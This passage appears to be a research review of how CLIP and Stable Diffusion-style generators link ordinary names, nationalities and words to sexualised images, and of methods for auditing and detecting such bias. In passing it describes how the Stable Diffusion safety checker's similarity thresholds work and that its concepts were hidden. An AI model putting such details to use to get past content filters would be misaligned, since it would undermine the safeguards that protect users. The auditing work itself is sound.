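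For the name with 94 flagged images, Kazemi and colleagues also listed the nearest words in OpenAI's model, and many were sexual. This evidence doesn't depend on the search or the safety checker, and it concerns the text encoder, the part of the model that generators use. The researchers published similar lists for three other names. All four lists contain short words such as "oh" and "yes", and the two men's lists contain swear words, so some words seem to lie close to almost any famous name. The first list, for a woman, had far more sexual words than either man's.

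They repeated the comparison with an ordinary photograph of her from the internet and again found several explicit words among the 200 nearest. The choice of words may have contributed to this result, because the collection contained many anatomical terms. Photographs of people seem to be close to such terms in general, since the same list includes "jaw", "cheek" and "thyroid".

### A successful female student

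Kazemi and colleagues also used inversion to look for gender bias. For "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 images as showing a man. When they added the word "female", it classified all 100 as showing a woman. They looked at these images and noticed that many contained bras or partial nudity, which the text does not mention.

They did not count these images or report how often the "male" version showed undress, so the size of the association is unknown. Still, this result is based on what people saw in the images rather than on the safety checker, whose design raises doubts about the counts for famous names.

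### How the safety checker works

Most of CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* consists of the words "More information needed", but it names OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as the model from which the checker derives. The source code published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, confirms this. The checker passes the image through a CLIP image encoder and computes the cosine similarity between the result and 17 stored concept vectors. The code also has three vectors labelled "special care".

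Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe the rule. The checker flags an image $x$ if its similarity to any of the concept vectors $c_i$ is above a threshold $\tau_i$:

$$\cos\big(g(x),\, c_i\big) > \tau_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Stable Diffusion then returns a black image. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed a note for the generator's model card, which explains that the developers set a value for each concept by hand and hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. *UnsafeBench* counts 20 concepts, presumably because it includes the three special ones, and gives "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples.

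The checker relies on CLIP embeddings, so the counts are partly circular. CLIP inversion produces an image whose vector is close to that of a name. If the name is close to words for nudity, the image's vector will tend to be close to them too, whatever a person would see in the picture. Because the checker measures this closeness, a flag may only confirm that the name and the explicit words are close in CLIP's space, which the word lists had already shown.

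The circularity is only partial because the search and the checker use different CLIP models. An image that resulted only from a quirk of ViT-B/16 might well score low with ViT-L/14. But OpenAI trained both models on the same data, so they probably share many associations. This could also affect the comparison between training sets, because the checker is more closely related to OpenAI's ViT-B/16 than to the OpenCLIP models, and its results may agree with ViT-B/16's more often. Part of the drop in the women's average from 66 to 17 could come from this. The comparison between the two LAION models is safer, because the checker is no more closely related to one than to the other.

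### How often the checker is wrong

Leu and colleagues tested the checker and two other classifiers on photographs with no explicit content. The checker wrongly flagged 131 of 11,685 photographs without people, or 1.1%. Its error rate was similar on COCO photographs of people and substantially higher on a more loosely collected set from the web. All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, including women who were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera.

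This bias could account for some of the difference between women's and men's names. It is unlikely to account for 94 flagged images out of 100 if the checker's error rate is close to its usual level. But nobody has measured that rate on inverted images, which look like neither photographs nor ordinary generated pictures. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* found that explicit-content classifiers are also biased by artistic style, so the unfamiliar style of inverted images could affect the error rate.

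In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), the checker blacked out 1.76% of roughly 260,000 generated images. Some were false alarms, such as images for "System Clock", while it let through images for an explicit term. *Safe Latent Diffusion* did not use it in experiments because of the checker's high rate of false alarms, but described it as suitable for warning users.

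A classifier that does not use CLIP would remove the circularity. NudeNet is one, according to *UnsafeBench*, but its developers trained it from scratch on real photographs, and *UnsafeBench* found classifiers of this kind the most vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in an image. The strange textures of an inverted image might confuse it too. Replacing the checker could also change the apparent gender gap, since *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) found that moderation systems vary considerably in both their strictness and the direction of their gender bias. A blind check by people, as in the forward test, would avoid these problems.

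Researchers still use CLIP to recognise nudity. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) presents a method that estimates what a half-finished picture will look like and compares the estimate with CLIP's vector for the word "nudity". The method and the safety checker both use CLIP ViT-L/14, so the checker would be a poor independent test of the method's results.

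### From CLIP to the generator

Even a perfect count would describe only CLIP. Kazemi and colleagues are concerned about generators, but none of their experiments uses one. They acknowledge that CLIP is "not typically operated in a generative way" and that its other uses need not show the same behaviour.

Their counts come from CLIP ViT-B/16, but Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder of ViT-L/14, according to CompVis. CLIP inversion also matches the image to the pooled embedding, a summary of the whole text, while Stable Diffusion reads the separate token vectors.

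A test on a generator could use the texts that Kazemi and colleagues inverted, or avoid real people by using occupations and places. A developer would invert ViT-L/14 for each text, generate several hundred images from the same text with Stable Diffusion 1, and have people count the explicit images in both groups. If the texts with high counts in CLIP also had high counts in the generator, it would be reasonable to suspect the encoder, though the denoising network could also be a source. If the two sets of counts were unrelated, the associations in CLIP would matter little in practice for this generator.

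### Explicit directions in the text encoder

Looking inside the text encoder is a more direct way to study what a generator receives. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this to detect prompts that ask for harmful images. It uses "NSFW" to mean sexual, violent, hateful and other harmful content.

They started from a weakness of the pooled embedding. They collected more than 35,000 harmless and harmful prompts, encoded them with CLIP and plotted the pooled vectors on a two-dimensional map, where the two groups overlapped considerably. For example, two sentences about a woman on a beach that differ only in whether she is naked lie close together, even though they lead to very different pictures. This is a good reason to be cautious about interpreting the closeness of a name and an explicit word in the same space. However, the map may exaggerate the overlap, because it shows the two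 directions in which the vectors vary most, which may not be the ones that best separate the groups.

Wang and colleagues then looked at the encoder's attention heads. Each layer of the encoder has several heads, which collect information from the tokens independently before the layer combines their outputs. Some heads clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, though not always for the same subjects. One head separated violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from harmless prompts, and another separated sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones.

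For each head, they looked for the direction that best separates the groups:

$$u = S^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The two $\mu$ are the head's average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and $S$ describes how much the outputs vary within each group. Suppose a head's output has only two numbers. On average, both are 1 higher for harmful prompts, but within each group the first has a variance of 1 and the second 0.04. If the two vary independently, the direction is $(1/1,\ 1/0.04) = (1, 25)$, which gives the second number 25 times the weight of the first because it is the more reliable sign. A prompt's score is the length of its output along this direction, averaged over all the heads.

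Applied to Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder and trained on 2,000 prompts, this simple score caught 98.3% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.85% of harmless ones. With only ten training prompts, its overall accuracy was 95.8%. It worked about as well in a larger CLIP encoder and in T5, a non-CLIP text encoder, so information about explicit content is easy to find in more than one type of encoder. The middle layers were the most informative in the CLIP encoders, and the later layers were the most informative in T5.

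Some of this accuracy may have come from the style of the prompts. The harmless prompts were captions from COCO, whereas many of the harmful ones were written by users of the Lexica website, so a detector could partly learn to distinguish captions from user-written prompts. Style can't explain all of the accuracy, because the score also caught 99.8% of the mainly sexual texts from LAION-COCO, which is a collection of captions.

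The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues removed a growing share of the harmful component from every token's representation and passed the result to Stable Diffusion 1.4. With a prompt that asked for a naked woman, the composition stayed the same until they had removed about two thirds of the component. It then changed abruptly, and the final picture showed only the woman's head and shoulders. Across 100 prompts, the number of harmful images fell as they removed more of the component, while the pictures still matched most of the rest of the prompt. Nudity in these pictures therefore depends at least partly on identifiable directions in the text encoder. Removing the component also reduced picture quality, so Wang and colleagues recommend the procedure for studying the encoder, not for repairing it.

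*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) addresses the limits of CLIP's final text embedding differently. It keeps the encoder fixed and trains a small network on top to rearrange the embeddings so that safe and harmful prompts are easier to tell apart. It then compares each prompt with groups of harmless and harmful concepts, because comparisons with individual concepts were less stable.

Both methods look for harmful requests, but a developer could adapt the one in *AEIOU* to find learned associations. They would compute a direction from sexual prompts only, use harmless prompts written in the same style for comparison, and score thousands of ordinary words and names. They could also examine the harmless captions that the existing detector wrongly flagged, probably about 200 of them. Scoring a word takes less than a millisecond and requires neither an explicit image nor a CLIP image encoder. A high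 score would justify only a forward test of the word in the generator.

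## Sexualised images from ordinary prompts

Prompt inversion and CLIP inversion can suggest that a word leads to explicit images, but only a generator's output can confirm it. Several studies have examined what generators produce when the prompt doesn't ask for sexual content. The best-known results come from a 2023 test of a version of Stable Diffusion that has since had several successors. Studies of newer models have addressed somewhat different questions.

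### Nationality and gender

*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) studied how Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest open version, depicts people when the prompt says little about them. Each prompt asked for a front-facing photo of a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender, and named one of 27 countries, one of six continents or no place. The study generated 50 images for each of the 136 prompts.

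The researchers began studying sexual content only after they noticed that the safety filter kept returning black squares for women from Latin America and a few other places. They then ran an explicit-content classifier on the images. The classifier scores each image from 0 to 1 in five categories, including "neutral" and "sexy" (sexually explicit but not pornographic).

The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for men, 0.06 for prompts that used only "person", 0.10 for nonbinary people and 0.26 for women. For Latin American women it was 0.63. For women from the UK, the paper gives 0.11 in the text but 0.16 in its results table.

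| Women from | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Mexico and the South American countries stand out, but the other results fit the paper's title less neatly. Images of women from Ethiopia and Japan scored about as low as those of women from the UK. Egypt scored lower than the USA, although the paper lists it among the sexualised nationalities.

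The scores are hard to interpret, even as averages, and a score of 0.63 does not mean that 63% of the images were explicit. Classifiers of this kind usually divide a total probability of 1 among their categories, so the average scores for "sexy" and "neutral" should add up to no more than 1. For Colombia, they add up to 1.24. The ranking may still be right, but the exact figures are doubtful.

The classifier could be stricter with some groups of women than with others, even if, as Ghosh and Caliskan argue, it tends to miss explicit images rather than wrongly flag others. The images themselves are better evidence. Those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips. The filter had also blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, which probably lowered those countries'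 scores.

The association depends on a combination of words. The classifier found no NSFW results for any country when the prompt contained "man" or "person", and the score was low for many countries when it contained "woman". A developer who tested a country's name only in prompts about landscapes or men would therefore probably find nothing. A forward test of a suspicious word needs some prompts that mention women, with a different country as the control.

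### Pictures of women in CLIP

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias*, looked for related associations in nine CLIP models. Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts. One of their experiments used ordinary, non-sexual photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 women and 20 men for each profession. For each photograph $w$, they computed how much closer it was to a set of sexual descriptions $A$, such as "person to kiss", than to a set of job titles $B$:

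$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

They then calculated an effect size $d$ by subtracting the men's average from the women's and dividing by the standard deviation over all the photographs. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive $d$ means that the women's photographs were more strongly associated with the sexual descriptions than the men's were. The effect was significant in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science, and $d$ reached 1.20 for business.

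A weakness of this measure is that $d$ can be positive even if women's photographs are no closer to the sexual descriptions than men's. Suppose both have a similarity of 0.18 to those descriptions, but the men's photographs have a similarity of 0.26 to "chief executive" and the women's only 0.24. Then $s$ is −0.08 for the men and −0.06 for the women, so the women seem more strongly associated with sex, when the difference comes entirely from the men's higher similarity to "chief executive". Comparing the photographs with the sexual descriptions alone would show whether the women's are actually closer to them.

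Another experiment avoids this problem by using pictures of the same people in different clothes. The pictures came from a research collection and showed ten White women with angry, sad or happy expressions, once in a black shirt and once in a bra. The experiment compared them with pairs of texts such as "angry person" and "person". In seven of the nine models, texts that named the anger matched the fully clothed pictures significantly better than the pictures in a bra when the expression was strong. The effect was weaker for sadness and mostly absent for happiness.

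Wolfe and colleagues also gave the photographs to a captioner that uses CLIP and generated 1,000 captions for each. Words for the women's emotions appeared less than half as often when the women were partially clothed. This is another reason to be cautious with prompts from captioners, since a caption of an explicit picture may leave out things the picture plainly shows.

The results varied between models. In ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1 uses, the effects were significant for medicine (1.11) and business (0.68), but small and not significant for anger and sadness. All these tests also use CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion lacks. They make it plausible that a generator would sexualise women in professional roles, but they don't measure whether it does.

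### Beauty terms in newer models

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested two more recent generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. They wrote 1,496 descriptions of men, women and non-binary people, using adjectives that GPT-4 had sorted into positive, negative and neutral. "Frizzy hair", for example, counted as negative. They gave the generators either the description itself or a longer version written by a language model.

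Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 of the images, with three raters per image. On a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work), 56% of the ratings were 1 and about 22% were 4 or higher. Agreement between raters was moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Dinkar and colleagues conclude that negative prompts consistently led to higher NSFW ratings, whatever the gender. The differences between groups give a more complicated picture:

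| Prompts | Average rating compared with neutral prompts for women |
|---|---|
| Men, neutral | +0.05 |
| Women, negative | +0.47 |
| Men, negative | +0.49 |
| Men, positive | +0.62 |

Negative wording raised the ratings, but for men, positive wording raised them at least as much. Perhaps any striking description of someone's appearance makes the generator show more of the body. The request for a full-length photo before every description would make this more likely. The raters also saw the prompt next to each image, so the wording itself may have influenced their judgment.

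With neutral prompts, images of men and women had nearly the same ratings, whereas Ghosh and Caliskan had found a large gap. The two studies used different prompts, models and ways of judging images, so this doesn't show that the gap has disappeared in newer models. Dinkar and colleagues did not vary nationality, so their study can't show whether the pattern for Latin American women persists.

### Explicit requests and news captions

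Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, report that 47.6% of images generated from sexually explicit prompts contained sexual content. To make the prompts, they had a language model rewrite captions from a collection of news photographs as explicit requests. They also turned off the generators' external safety filters. The figure therefore measures how often the models produced sexual content when prompted for it, not whether they associate it with ordinary prompts.

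The original captions, which the researchers used as a control, are more informative about associations. Eight people rated the images, and each image received at least four votes. Each percentage in the table is based on 50 images and includes images with only mild sexual content.

| Model | Original news captions | Captions rewritten as explicit requests |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 2% | 66% |
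| AbsoluteReality | 2% | 54% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 2% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 36% |
| SDXL | 0% | 32% |

Three of the 250 images generated from ordinary captions were sexual (1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 3.5%), though another table in the paper implies there were only two.

The average could be this low even if a particular word were strongly associated with sexual images. If one caption in 100 contained a word that led to sexual images half the time, that word would add only half a percentage point to the average. News captions also rarely describe bodies. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced no sexual images from them, but in the study of beauty terms it was one of the two generators with a substantial share of high NSFW ratings.

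The researchers also rewrote captions to ask for harmful stereotypes, and 11.2% of the resulting images were sexual. At least one of the published stereotype prompts includes sexual details, so some of these images may have been sexual because the prompt asked for it. We can't tell how many without reading all the prompts.

### Sexual and abusive images in LAION

The usual explanation for unrequested sexual images is the training data. Wolfe and colleagues cite an early audit of the LAION-400M dataset that found pornographic images and misogynistic text. Later work on the larger LAION-5B also found images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the organisation behind the datasets, withdrew LAION-5B and later released a cleaned version.

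Cleaning the dataset did not change existing models. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that widely used models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, were trained on earlier versions of the dataset. LAION also distributes links to images, not the images themselves, so withdrawing the list does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

An audit of this kind shows what a model could have learned from. To explain an association with a particular word, it would have to show that explicit images appear more often with that word than with comparable words. *Safe Latent Diffusion* made this comparison for countries and found a matching bias in Stable Diffusion's images. Ghosh and Caliskan report findings consistent with this but do not blame the dataset alone, noting that the people who annotated images for LAION may have added their own biases. Stable Diffusion was also trained further on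 images that a program had selected for their beauty, so the tastes of the people whose ratings trained that program could affect how the model depicts women.

### From data to output

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive attempt to measure how far training data predict a model's biases. The team used automatic tools to find nearly 200 million people in the dataset's images and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. They also counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories. A linear fit based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the data.

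This correlation is strong, but it concerns gender bias in general, not explicit content. It also doesn't show that the counted images caused the bias, because captions that mention the same category may have other things in common. A similar study of explicit content would count the explicit images that accompany each word and compare the counts with how often a generator produces such images for that word.

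Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, looked at where such a bias enters the generator. They changed only the gender in a prompt, kept the same starting noise, and found that objects the prompt did not mention appeared at different rates for women and men. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoded neutral prompt was closer to the masculine version (similarity 0.931) than to the feminine one (0.909) before any denoising. In version 2.0, the gap in the encoded prompts was 0.002, but the finished latents still differed by about as much as in version 1.4. This suggests that the denoising network contributes to the bias, although similarities between encoded prompts are not directly comparable with similarities between latents. The same method could trace where nudity enters if the prompt's country were changed instead of its gender.

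Changing the training data, retraining the model and repeating the test would give stronger evidence that the data cause an association. OpenAI came close to this when it filtered DALL-E 2's training data, but it reported a change in gender balance, not in unrequested nudity.

F-Lite's developers trained it only on images labelled safe for work. Dinkar and colleagues still found no significant difference between its ratings and those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and published examples from both models include nudity. A "safe" label on the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model won't produce nudity. But this comparison can't rule out an effect of the data's content, because the two models differ in more than their data and nobody outside the company knows how accurate the labels were.

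A better comparison is between SDXL and Juggernaut-XL, whose developers trained SDXL further and advertised the result as able to produce explicit content. For explicit requests, the raters found sexual content in 16 of 50 SDXL images and 25 of 50 Juggernaut-XL images, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the full set of images, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.6% for SDXL and 32.6% for Juggernaut-XL. In the rated sample, the tool made few false alarms but missed most of the sexual images, so both rates are probably too low. The further training therefore seems to have considerably increased the model's ability to produce sexual images. For ordinary news captions, the raters found one sexual image from Juggernaut-XL and none from SDXL, too few to tell whether the training also strengthened any association between ordinary prompts and sexual content.

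## Searching for prompts that trigger a chosen attribute

Ghosh and Caliskan came upon the sexualised images of Latin American women by chance. An automatic search could look for such associations systematically. Prompt inversion is close to such a search, but it tries to reproduce one particular picture, including the background and lighting, which matter little in an audit. To turn it into an audit, a developer can replace the target image with a target attribute $a$, such as a male face or nudity:

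$$s^* = \underset{s}{\arg\max}\; \Pr[A = a \mid s]$$

Here $s$ is a prompt, $A$ is the attribute that the generated image shows, and the probability is taken over many random starts. This probability is the first of the two rates that define a learned association, and ordinary inversion never measures it.

The formula alone has a useless solution, because the surest way to get male faces is to ask for men. The search must also exclude prompts that name the attribute, which is the hard part.

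### Bias-Guided Prompt Search

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built such an audit from Visually Guided Decoding. They kept its language model and beam search but replaced the CLIP score with a classifier's estimate of the attribute. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, looks for the prompt with the highest value of

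$$\log P_{\text{LM}}(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(A = a \mid z_i, s)\right)$$

The first term is the probability that the language model Mistral 7B assigns to the prompt. The model is instructed to describe a photo of a person without mentioning gender or using gendered pronouns, so this term is meant to favour fluent, gender-neutral prompts. The second term averages the classifier's estimate over $K = 10$ random starts $z_i$, so that a prompt can't score highest because of one atypical image.

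The weight $\lambda$ strongly affects which prompt scores higher. Suppose the classifier gives two 20-token prompts average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 10$, the second prompt scores higher if its tokens are, on average, less than 1.3 times as improbable as the first's. With $\lambda = 100$, that limit rises to almost 19 times.

The classifier can score an unfinished picture because it reads the activations in the middle of the denoising network, using one linear function per denoising step. As in Visually Guided Decoding, the beam search scores 100 extended prompts at each step and keeps the best ten. Here it starts from a fixed opening, such as "A photo of a person working as a", adds up to 20 tokens and samples the extensions at random from the language model's suggestions. Because of this sampling, each run ends at a different prompt, whereas an ordinary beam search would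 return the same one every time. Finding a prompt takes about 20,000 passes through the denoising network, or 2.4 minutes on a fast graphics card. According to the cost analysis by Plitsis and colleagues, the search denoises the random starts halfway only once, then runs one more step for each candidate. The classifier's score therefore reflects the immediate effect of the new words, which may differ from their effect over a whole generation.

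### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

For each setting, Plitsis and colleagues produced 100 prompts and used a language model to help remove those that revealed the attribute. They generated ten images from each remaining prompt, then classified the images with a different classifier from the one that had guided the search. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias.

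| Source of the prompts | Male share, original | Male share, debiased | Female share, original | Female share, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Language model, told to be neutral | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Language model, told to bias subtly | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Search ($\lambda = 100$) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| PEZ | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

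The male share rises from 0.53 with the human-written prompts to 0.91 with the prompts found by the search, but the two sets describe different jobs. The human-written prompts include some occupations that the model draws mostly as men and others that it draws mostly as women, and these largely cancel out. The search can choose occupations drawn mostly as men, such as mechanic, and avoid those drawn mostly as women, such as nurse.

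A better comparison is the language model told to bias the picture subtly while seeming neutral. It reached 0.85 without access to the generator, and its 95% interval overlaps with the search's. Much of the male bias is therefore easy to guess from common stereotypes. The search was more useful for female faces, where it raised the share from 0.46 to 0.66. In the debiased model, however, the search reached only 0.42, below the 0.51 for human-written prompts.

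With the occupation fixed in advance, the search raised the female share for engineers from 0.21 to 0.68 and the male share for nurses from 0.40 to 0.61, compared with neutral prompts from the language model. These results are better evidence that the added description matters, because the search could not choose the job.

PEZ, adapted to follow the classifier's gradient, reached a male share of 0.80, but 94% of its prompts revealed the gender. Unless Plitsis and colleagues replaced those prompts, the 0.80 is based on only about six. They report that all of the prompts for female faces revealed the gender, which should have left none to test. PEZ's male prompts also had about 11 times the perplexity of those found by the search.

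The search had the same problem to a lesser degree. At $\lambda = 10$, 2% of its male prompts for the original model revealed the gender, compared with 17% at $\lambda = 100$. A stronger push towards the attribute increases the score gained by naming it. Some of the published examples contain clues that the filter missed, including the pronoun "her" and a mention of the person's breasts.

Results for race were weaker. In the original model, the share of Black faces was 0.10 with human-written prompts and 0.27 with prompts found by the search. In the debiased model, it was 0.23 with human-written prompts and 0.19 with prompts found by the search.

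### The words that shift the result

Adding a few words to a prompt sometimes had a large effect on gender. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the male share from 65% to 95%. For artists, "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. A developer who tested only occupation names would miss these effects.

To find influential words, Plitsis and colleagues compared the average male share of prompts that contain a word with that of prompts that don't. Words such as "saxophone" and "thoughtful" were associated with men, and "library" and "cozy" with women. This comparison can't separate a word's effect from that of the words that usually appear with it, since a prompt that mentions a saxophone will often also mention a jazz musician. Isolating the effect of a single word requires a forward test that changes one word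 at a time.

One pair of published prompts comes close to such a test. Both describe a medical professional in a hospital who wears a lab coat. When the person held a stethoscope, 67% of the pictures showed men, compared with 30% when the person held a clipboard. But these percentages appear to come from nine and ten pictures. If the object made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. The samples are so small that the paper uses the same violinist prompt, with 56% women, as an example of both female bias and balance.

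### Newer generators

The search also works with later models, although each needs its own classifier. The table shows its best result at any value of $\lambda$.

| Generator | Male: told to bias | Male: search | Female: told to bias | Female: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| SDXL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Flux | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
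| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

As with version 1.5, the search had a clear advantage on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL only for female faces. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, telling the language model to bias the picture worked better than the search in both directions. Plitsis and colleagues used only one random start per candidate for these two models to save computing time, which may have made the classifier's guidance too noisy. So there is little evidence yet that the search beats a well-instructed language model on current designs.

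The search can also help repair a model. Plitsis and colleagues trained the debiased model further, either on prompts from the search or on standard occupation prompts. When they repeated the search for male bias at $\lambda = 100$, the male share was 0.47 after training on the search prompts and 0.71 after training on the occupation prompts.

### What a concept is made of

A prompt from this search raises the rate of an attribute, but it doesn't show which ideas the model combines when it draws a given concept. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, address this with a method called Conceptor. It writes a concept such as "secretary" as a weighted sum of token vectors:

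$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0$$

Each $w_i$ is the vector of a real token, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $n$ is 50, so the tokens that make up the soft prompt are known.

To find the weights, Conceptor generates 100 pictures of the concept with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and adds noise to them. A small neural network computes a weight for each candidate token from its vector. Training adjusts this network so that the weighted sum of the vectors helps the generator predict the noise, which is also how PH2P scores a prompt. Another loss term encourages the 50 largest weights to account for nearly all of the sum. Because tokens with similar meanings have similar vectors, they tend to get similar weights. When Chefer and colleagues learned each weight separately instead, the CLIP similarity between the original and reconstructed pictures fell from 0.870 to 0.780.

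The words Conceptor found for "secretary" included "clerk", but also "wife", "girl" and "ladies". Those for "opera singer" included "obese". A recovered prompt might contain such a word once without showing how important it is, whereas Conceptor gives the word a weight. A developer can lower that weight while keeping the random seed fixed to see what changes in the image.

Conceptor can also identify the few tokens that matter for a single picture. It removes one token at a time, regenerates the picture and discards the token if the two pictures are nearly identical, as measured by CLIP. For the word "painter", the remaining tokens included a famous artist's name in 67 of 100 pictures, although the prompt named no artist. In the published examples, removing these names changed the painting in the picture or made it disappear.

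The results were fairly stable. With new pictures and a new starting point, about eight of the ten most heavily weighted tokens stayed the same for concrete concepts and seven for abstract ones. Chefer and colleagues also showed people several pictures of a concept and asked which description fit the pictures best. Of 160 answers, 70% favoured Conceptor's description, 27% BLIP-2's caption and 3% PEZ's.

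A token's weight does not show what the token would produce as a prompt by itself. For example, "link" produced a video-game character on its own, but in the mixture for "bridge" it added a solid connection between the two sides. Conceptor also searches only the 5,000 tokens with the highest CLIP similarity to the pictures, so it could miss a word that the denoising network links to the concept but that has a low CLIP similarity.

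A developer could decompose an innocent phrase, such as a nationality followed by "woman", and look for sexual words with large weights. If lowering those weights removed nudity from the generated images, that would be strong evidence of how the model represents the phrase. Chefer and colleagues decomposed 188 concepts, including a few words related to sex, but did not publish the decompositions of those words.

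### How words combine

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, measure what each word of a prompt contributes to a picture. Their starting point is the information that a text $y$ carries about a picture or pixel $x$:

$$i(y; x) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha) - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid y) \rVert^2\, d\alpha$$

The two $\hat\epsilon$ are the network's noise estimates without and with the text, and the integral covers all noise levels $\alpha$. If the text changes the estimate considerably, it carries a lot of information about that part of the picture. For two words, Zawar and colleagues split the total into four parts:

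$$i(y_1, y_2; x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

Redundancy $r$ is what the words have in common, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each contributes alone, and synergy $s$ is what only the combination provides. They define redundancy as

$$r = \min_i\,[-\log p(y_i)] - \min_i\,[-\log p(y_i \mid x)]$$

and take the probability of each word, $p(y_i)$, from the language model BERT.

Synergy is the most relevant part for explicit content, because Ghosh and Caliskan found the strongest associations only when a country and "woman" appeared together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "woman" carries 1 bit of information about an area of bare skin, "Colombian" carries 2 bits, and the two together carry 7. If the words' values of $-\log p(y_i)$ are 6 and 9 bits, subtracting the information each word carries leaves 5 and 7, so redundancy is $6 - \min(5, 7) = 1$ bit. "Woman" then has no unique information, "Colombian"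 has 1 bit, and synergy accounts for the other 5. A recovered prompt would list both words without showing that the effect depends on their combination.

Under this definition, redundancy is always at least as large as the information from the more common word, so that word's own contribution is never positive. Two words that affect a picture equally can therefore get different scores because one is rarer in text.

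Zawar and colleagues combined 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and treated high redundancy as a sign that the model already assumes that gender. For doctors, redundancy was 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female". For babysitters, it was 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". The scores fit familiar stereotypes, but they come from one picture per prompt, and BERT's word probabilities may account for part of the differences.

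Zawar and colleagues also tested redundancy by deleting words. In one picture, "mouse" was redundant beside "laptop", and deleting it changed little, while deleting "laptop" changed the picture drastically. A developer could use DiffusionPID's scores to decide which odd words in a recovered prompt deserve a forward test. In the goblin prompt, for example, the scores might help the developer choose between "criticalrole" and "believes". But DiffusionPID can assess only words already found, it requires access to the model, and Zawar and colleagues compared only two phrases at a time.

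### The closest work on explicit content

Plitsis and colleagues tested gender, race and age, not explicit content. A limited search of recent preprints found no study that uses prompt inversion to audit explicit associations by recovering words from explicit pictures and testing them in the generator, though one may exist elsewhere. Kazemi and colleagues did similar work with CLIP inversion, but it goes from words to pictures and tests CLIP, not the generator. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) learns a soft token from pictures that people have rated, but uses it to remove content, not to find associated words.

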